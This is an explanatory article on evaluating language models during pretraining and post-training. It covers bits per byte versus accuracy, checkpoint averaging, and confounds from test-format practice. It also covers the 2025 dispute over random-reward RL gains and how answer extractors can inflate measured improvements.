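Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same measure for the small and large models. The 95.3% for HellaSwag is therefore how often small models' bits per byte predicted the order of large models' bits per byte, not how often they predicted which large model would choose more correct endings. The prediction errors seem to be calculated the same way, so the 0.4% for MMLU is probably the error in predicting bits per byte, not accuracy.

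Averaging the scores of a model's last few checkpoints reduces noise further and requires no extra training. In tests that used the ranking of 60-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models, averaging at both sizes raised decision accuracy from 92.4% to 94.0% on HellaSwag and from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average score over all 30 benchmarks. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, it added only 0.1 points. Averaging the small models' checkpoints also reduced prediction error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks, including from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K, but slightly increased it on MMLU.

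If the fluctuations were independent, averaging four checkpoints would halve the noise. But neighboring checkpoints come from the same run and have very similar weights, so the real reduction is probably smaller. Averaging can also help a developer who wants to stop a weak run early. At almost every point in training, a moving average of recent scores predicted the models' final ranking better than a single checkpoint did.

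### Different measures at different scales

Ettinger and colleagues built a set of benchmarks called OlmoBaseEval for developing Olmo 3, and they change the measure as the models grow.

| Purpose | Measure |
|---|---|
| Comparing data with small models, roughly up to 1 billion parameters | Bits per byte of the correct answer |
| Following the final pretraining run and midtraining, a later stage with selected data | ARC and MMLU: letter accuracy; HellaSwag: answer-text accuracy with per-character correction; mathematics: final answers in written solutions |

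Their largest from-scratch data experiments trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. At that size, the benchmarks in the second row were generally too hard to show improvement, but bits per byte showed progress even in models with 190 million parameters.

They used bits per byte to choose how much text to take from each source. First, they trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens of a different mix. They used about five times as many models as sources, so 24 web topics would require about 120 models. For each benchmark, they then fitted an equation that predicted bits per byte from the proportions in the mix. Finally, they searched for the mix with the lowest predicted average, while limiting how often the training data could repeat any source.

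The differences that guide such choices can be small. In one test with 1-billion-parameter models, the chosen mix averaged 1.005 bits per byte on the question-answering benchmarks. Combining it with extra copies of high-quality documents lowered this to 0.993. For a ten-byte answer, the difference is 0.12 bits, which makes the correct text about 9% more probable. That gain could change many of a model's answers or none, depending on how close the wrong options' probabilities are to the correct one's.

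Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions, because models tended to switch between predicting the more common and the less common answer. If 60% of the answers were "yes", a model that always answered yes would score 60% and one that always answered no would score 40%. A slight shift toward one answer between two checkpoints could then change accuracy by up to 20 points without any change in reading ability.

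They also replaced the 1,000-question samples used in OLMES with full benchmarks where possible. Such samples are reasonable for comparing very different models, but more questions make small differences between training runs easier to detect.

The researchers also grouped benchmarks by how similarly they ranked 70 open models. Benchmarks scored by answer text ranked the models much like those with short written answers, and unlike those scored by letter. So a benchmark's format, as well as its subject, can affect the ranking. To separate the effects of format and subject, they made lettered versions of five benchmarks that normally require written answers, including SQuAD and DROP.

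### What bits per byte leaves out

Bits per byte uses only the correct answer, so a model can improve on it while making worse choices. The next table shows invented probabilities for two options from the mineral question at three checkpoints. "Luster" is correct, and "weight" is the strongest wrong option. Both words have six letters, so dividing by length doesn't affect the choice.

| Checkpoint | P(luster) | P(weight) | Bits per byte | Choice | Luster's share of the two |
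|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 1.11 | luster, right | 62.5% |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.94 | weight, wrong | 40.0% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 1.16 | luster, right | 66.7% |

Checkpoint 2 has the best bits per byte but the only wrong answer. This could happen if the model had learned that questions about minerals usually have short, technical answers, which would make both words more probable. The last column also changes smoothly, but it takes the wrong option into account and puts the checkpoints in a more sensible order. Its weakness is that, unlike bits per byte, it depends on how well the wrong options are written.

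Averaging over many questions can hide the same problem. A model may become much more certain of answers it already chose correctly, which lowers average bits per byte without adding a correct choice. Bits per byte can also improve because the training text is closer in style to the answers. The measure is computed from the answer's text, so it doesn't show whether a model can use option letters, which the model will need to do if developers later score it by letter.

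### When bits per byte and accuracy agree

The link is strong when models differ widely in ability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and benchmark scores across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of models by bits per byte agreed with their ranking on the harder benchmarks. But correctly ranking two models that differ only in their training data is harder than getting a high correlation across models of very different ability.

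DataDecide tests that harder case. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports that, in DataDecide, continuous measures based on likelihood made results on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the large models' compute. This helps narrow down a long list of data mixes. If the 80% figure is the share of pairs ordered correctly, one choice in five would still be wrong, probably mostly between mixes of similar quality.

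*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that average accuracy on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and OpenBookQA, followed a single curve against bits per byte, measured on ordinary held-out text rather than on benchmark answers. The same curve fit models of several sizes, trained with several methods for stretching a limited supply of data. Because an average can hide opposite deviations on individual benchmarks, this result supports forecasts of overall progress better than forecasts of a single score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also fits curves between loss and benchmark results, but does so separately for each benchmark.

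Accuracy and bits per byte can lead to the same broad decision on a single benchmark, even when accuracy is noisy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compares batch sizes, the amount of text a model processes before each update, for models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It reports both measures for HellaSwag and for an average of eight tasks. Very large batches did poorly at every model size and intermediate ones tended to do best, in line with the loss on held-out text. The benchmark results varied much more than the loss, so they would be less useful for choosing between two similar batch sizes.

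On some benchmarks, accuracy is not useful for comparing small models. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, tested a new architecture with 135 million to 1 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks. On eight of them, every model was at chance or scored below 3%. The researchers split the other twelve into three groups and reported answer-text accuracy, scores for written answers, or bits per byte, depending on the group. Where only bits per byte is available, someone would have to train a larger model to find out whether an improvement leads to more correct answers.

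## Following a model through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

A scoring method that suits a base model often fails after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Letter scoring works for a base model that has learned to answer with letters, but it can be inaccurate for later versions that begin their response with a sentence or their reasoning. Scoring the written answer works better for those versions, but a base model may never state its answer clearly.

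If developers change the scoring method between training stages, measured accuracy jumps at the changeover, and the jump combines the effects of training and the new method. Keeping one method avoids this, but the score can still move because the model's answer format changes during training. Suppose a model states the right answer in 70% of its responses at every checkpoint, while the share of those answers that the extractor recovers rises from 60% to 98%. If the extractor never reads a wrong response as right, measured accuracy rises from 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% to 0.70 × 0.98 = 68.6%, a gain of 26.6 points with no increase in right answers.

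The change in format can even hide a drop in the share of right answers. If that share fell from 70% to 60% over the same period, the score would still rise from 42% to 58.8%. Such format changes may come early in a run. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) cites a report by Xiaomi's developers that the first steps of reinforcement learning mainly adapted their MiMo model to the answer extractor.

### Practice with test-like questions

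Models can also learn to handle a test's format before instruction tuning. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied models whose training data resembles a test without containing its questions. For example, Qwen 1.5 and OLMo 1.7 (also called OLMo-7B-0424) had instruction data in their pretraining text. The researchers don't consider this cheating, but they argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

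They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the compute used in pretraining, and c is the point where accuracy starts to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the gap between newer and older models trained with the same compute. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data and fitted the equation again. The practice data was about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

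| Benchmark and scoring | Gap (points) | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, letters | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, written answers | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, letters | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, letters | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, answer text | 0.8 | |
| ARC-Challenge, answer text | 0.1 | |
| HellaSwag, answer text | 1.2 | |

The newer models were well ahead when scored on answer letters but not when scored on answer text, so most of their lead on these three benchmarks seems to come from practice with lettered questions. Answer-text scoring could miss some of a strong model's knowledge, but the fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that the practice questions for MMLU are largely reading comprehension, so they probably taught the older models few of the facts that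 MMLU tests. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 worked problems can teach mathematics as well as format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created such a gap deliberately. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, which then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When they then fine-tuned both groups on the same data, each gap shrank to 0.6 points.

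Practice also changed the scale at which abilities seemed to appear. Without it, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After 64,000 practice questions, the rise began at 5.6 × 10²⁰, the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. The sudden rise on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's probabilities and changes smoothly. A sudden gain on MMLU may well mark the point at which models learn to handle lettered questions, but this doesn't explain jumps on tasks without answer options.

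The same test could help explain gains from midtraining. If MMLU accuracy rises by eight points after a developer adds question-and-answer data, the developer could fine-tune the checkpoints from before and after on the same practice questions to see whether the gap lasts. A lasting gap is better evidence of new knowledge, since a gap that disappears suggests the gain came from practice with the format.

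Wang and Heckel replaced the practice data with a short course of reinforcement learning. The model first trains on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. In the second stage, it gets a reward when an answer matches the most common one among its 32 attempts. The method raised the correlation between model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, from 0.58 to 0.91.

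In the original papers, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model. This gap almost disappeared when Wang and Heckel gave every model the same preparation, although DeepSeek's R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's reasoning, stayed ahead. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the published scores were 0.6% for one Llama base model and 50.0% for its version trained by reinforcement learning. After the same preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%.

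The researchers attribute most of the lost lead to familiarity with the task. However, the preparation is also reinforcement learning, so it may have given the base model the same real improvement the other models already had. Training on half of MATH-500 gave nearly equal scores on both halves. This makes memorization of the test questions an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out better problem-solving.

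### The 2025 dispute over reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to each training problem, and a program rewards those with the right answer. An algorithm such as GRPO then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way but replaced the correct-answer reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

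In a May 2025 essay, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one. In most of them, the starting model's score was well below its score in official releases or standardized tests. The essay lists prompt format, answer parsing, sampling temperature and token limits among the possible causes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% in a standardized test. The table shows the gain from each reward over both baselines.

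| What earned the reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Chance, half of the time | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Anything inside a LaTeX box | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

With the higher baseline, correct rewards keep about half of their gain, random rewards keep less than a third, and the format reward keeps none. But the last column compares scores from two different setups. The trained models weren't retested, and their scores might also have risen in a better setup.

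Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) report the 64.3% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They avoided this problem by testing base and trained models with the same software. They also averaged several runs and tuned the sampling settings for each model. These are their results for models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition problems written after the model's training data was collected.

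| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.3 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 82.9 | 10.7 |

The three models in the middle, all trained by reinforcement learning, gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. That is 42% to 52% of the 29.1 points Shao and colleagues reported, although the comparison is rough because the training runs differed. On AIME 2025, none of the three gained as much as 3.3 points, the value of one problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to older tests, but a modest improvement could also fail to show up on 30 problems this hard.

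Models that had already learned to reason gained less. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 84.9% on MATH-500, and nine versions with further reinforcement learning scored between 84.1% and 87.9%. Only one of them, DeepScaleR, improved significantly across the benchmarks. This fits the idea that much of the usual gain comes from learning the format, but a model at 85% also has less room to improve.

### Why wrong and random rewards could help

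Some of the gains in *Spurious Rewards* came from a change in how the model solved problems. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained Python code, which the model couldn't run. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with weak or meaningless rewards, about 90% or more of its responses used code. Making the original model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared.

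So a reward for format can increase the number of right answers, even if the model learns no new mathematics. A better prompt might remove this kind of gain, though a better extractor wouldn't. Shao and colleagues found the model so sensitive to its prompt that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise its starting score.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and also found gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but little or no benefit for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Training mostly brought the Qwen model up to the score it already had without a chat template. The paper attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

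Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so researchers also looked for a cause in GRPO itself. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Clipping can favor responses that were already likely, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B meant responses with code. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw a similar bias in a much simpler problem with two equally good choices. GRPO drifted toward whichever choice started out more likely, while a standard algorithm, REINFORCE, behaved as expected.

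Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even without contamination. *Checking the Checkers* describes one competing account, which holds that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and that models outside the Qwen family can gain too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and found that the effect depended on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a math problem. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so they don't settle which explanation is right.

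### Re-scoring saved responses

Lyu measured the effect of answer format by scoring the same saved responses with different extractors. The main comparison covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair consisting of a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Lyu tested them on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, none of which was part of that training. The average gain over the base models was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code and 4.0 points with Lyu's own extractor, which accepts an answer in a LaTeX box or stated in the text.

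By this measure, 82% of the gain came from format and 18% remained. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, 23% remained. Among responses with a readable answer, 26.6% of those from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% of those from the trained models. An extractor that looks only for boxes therefore missed far more of the base models' answers.

Comparing Qwen2.5-7B with its SimpleRL-Zoo version shows how much the measured gain depends on the answer extractor. These are the gains on the same 500 ARC-Challenge questions, with a prompt that asked for a boxed answer.

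| Where the extractor looks | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|
| Only in the last box | +30.6 |
| In a box or an explicit statement (Lyu's) | +9.8 |
| In a box, then for letters in the text | +1.0 |
| On a line with "Answer:" and a letter | −1.8 |

Even the 9.8 figure is too high, because Lyu's extractor missed some base-model answers that wrote out the whole option on its own line. The third extractor found these answers.

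The result doesn't apply to every model or test. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with the DAPO method, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, with a 95% interval from −19% to 20%. The base model already boxed its answers when asked. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the smaller base and trained models both boxed nearly all their readable answers, so the format gain was close to zero with extractors that read only boxes. The low baselines in the 2025 dispute probably had other causes too, such as the prompt or the token limit. Lyu generated new responses with new prompts, so the 82% isn't an estimate for any published result.

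The extractor can matter just as much for instruction-tuned models. In *Learning to Look*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, on 425 questions about images from the MMMU benchmark. They call the model "pretrained" because they hadn't yet fine-tuned it themselves. It scored 0.089 with the default extractor, largely because the extractor couldn't parse its long, step-by-step responses.

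Zhao and colleagues then re-scored the saved responses of every model with the same rules, applied in this order:

1. Take the last explicit answer phrase.
2. Look for an option letter in bold.
3. Apply the original rule to the last line that isn't blank.
4. Look for the text of exactly one option in the last 300 characters.

For open-ended questions, they compared the final answer with the key and allowed a 1% error in numbers. The score rose to 0.551, or about 234 right answers instead of 38, although the model and its responses had not changed. The new score may not be exact, because the last rule could still credit an option that the response mentions only to reject. Under the same rules, a version fine-tuned on ordinary image questions scored 0.565. If that version had written short answers the default extractor could read, the same training would have appeared to add almost 48 points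 instead of 1.4.

### Separating format from ability

Developers can keep track of format and ability with four steps:

1. Re-score the saved responses of every checkpoint with one validated extractor.
2. Report the share of responses with no readable answer beside accuracy.
3. Give the base model few-shot examples.
4. Plot a probability-based score as a second line.

Validating the extractor requires reading responses from every stage, since a rule that works on the final model may miss the base model's answers. In a pilot with a Llama 3.1 8B pair, accuracy measured with Lyu's extractor fell 19 points because, after training, the answers appeared in places the extractor didn't search. Re-scoring can't recover an answer cut off by the token limit or show what the base model would have written with a better prompt.

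The no-answer rate shows whether accuracy rose because the extractor could find answers in more responses. Lyu recommends measuring it on the base model before reinforcement learning begins. However, even when two models have similar rates, the extractor may miss correct answers more often for one than the other. Lyu's extractor found an answer in 87% of the base models' responses and 88% of the trained models', but the answers it missed were more often correct for the trained models. The rate also doesn't count responses from which the extractor took an answer other than the one the model gave.

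Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a real gain in reasoning should at least exceed what few-shot prompting achieves. But examples can also change how the model solves the problem, as the Python instruction did, and a poor choice or order of examples can lower the score. If the base model still scores lower with few-shot prompting, a developer can't tell from that result alone whether it lacks ability or just practice with the format. Giving both models the same fine-tuning helps distinguish the two, but it takes more compute and may teach the subject as well as the format.

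For the second line, the software can use letter scoring at every checkpoint, with the same plain prompt and solved examples and no chat template. Extraction errors can't affect this score, but changes in letter skill can. The model also can't reason in writing, so a flat line doesn't prove that its reasoning hasn't improved. Jo and colleagues' method reads the letter probabilities after the model has written out its reasoning, so the score includes any benefit from that reasoning, but cutting a response off too early can still lower it.

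None of the four steps can detect memorized questions. Detecting them requires new questions, ideally written after the model's training data was collected, and enough of them to show a modest gain.

Here is what the results might look like for one model on a four-option test. The numbers are invented.

| | Base | Instruction-tuned | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original extractor | 42% | 61% | 73% |
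| Accuracy, validated extractor | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| No answer found, validated extractor | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Accuracy, letter probabilities | 69% | 69% | 69% |

From the first stage to the last, measured accuracy rises 31 points with the original extractor and 8 with the validated one. If the validated extractor read every other response correctly, the base model answered between 68% and 72% of the questions correctly in writing and the final model between 76% and 77%, so the real gain in written answers was between 4 and 9 points. The flat last row suggests that this gain came from working through the questions in writing rather than from new knowledge, if the model's letter skill stayed the same.
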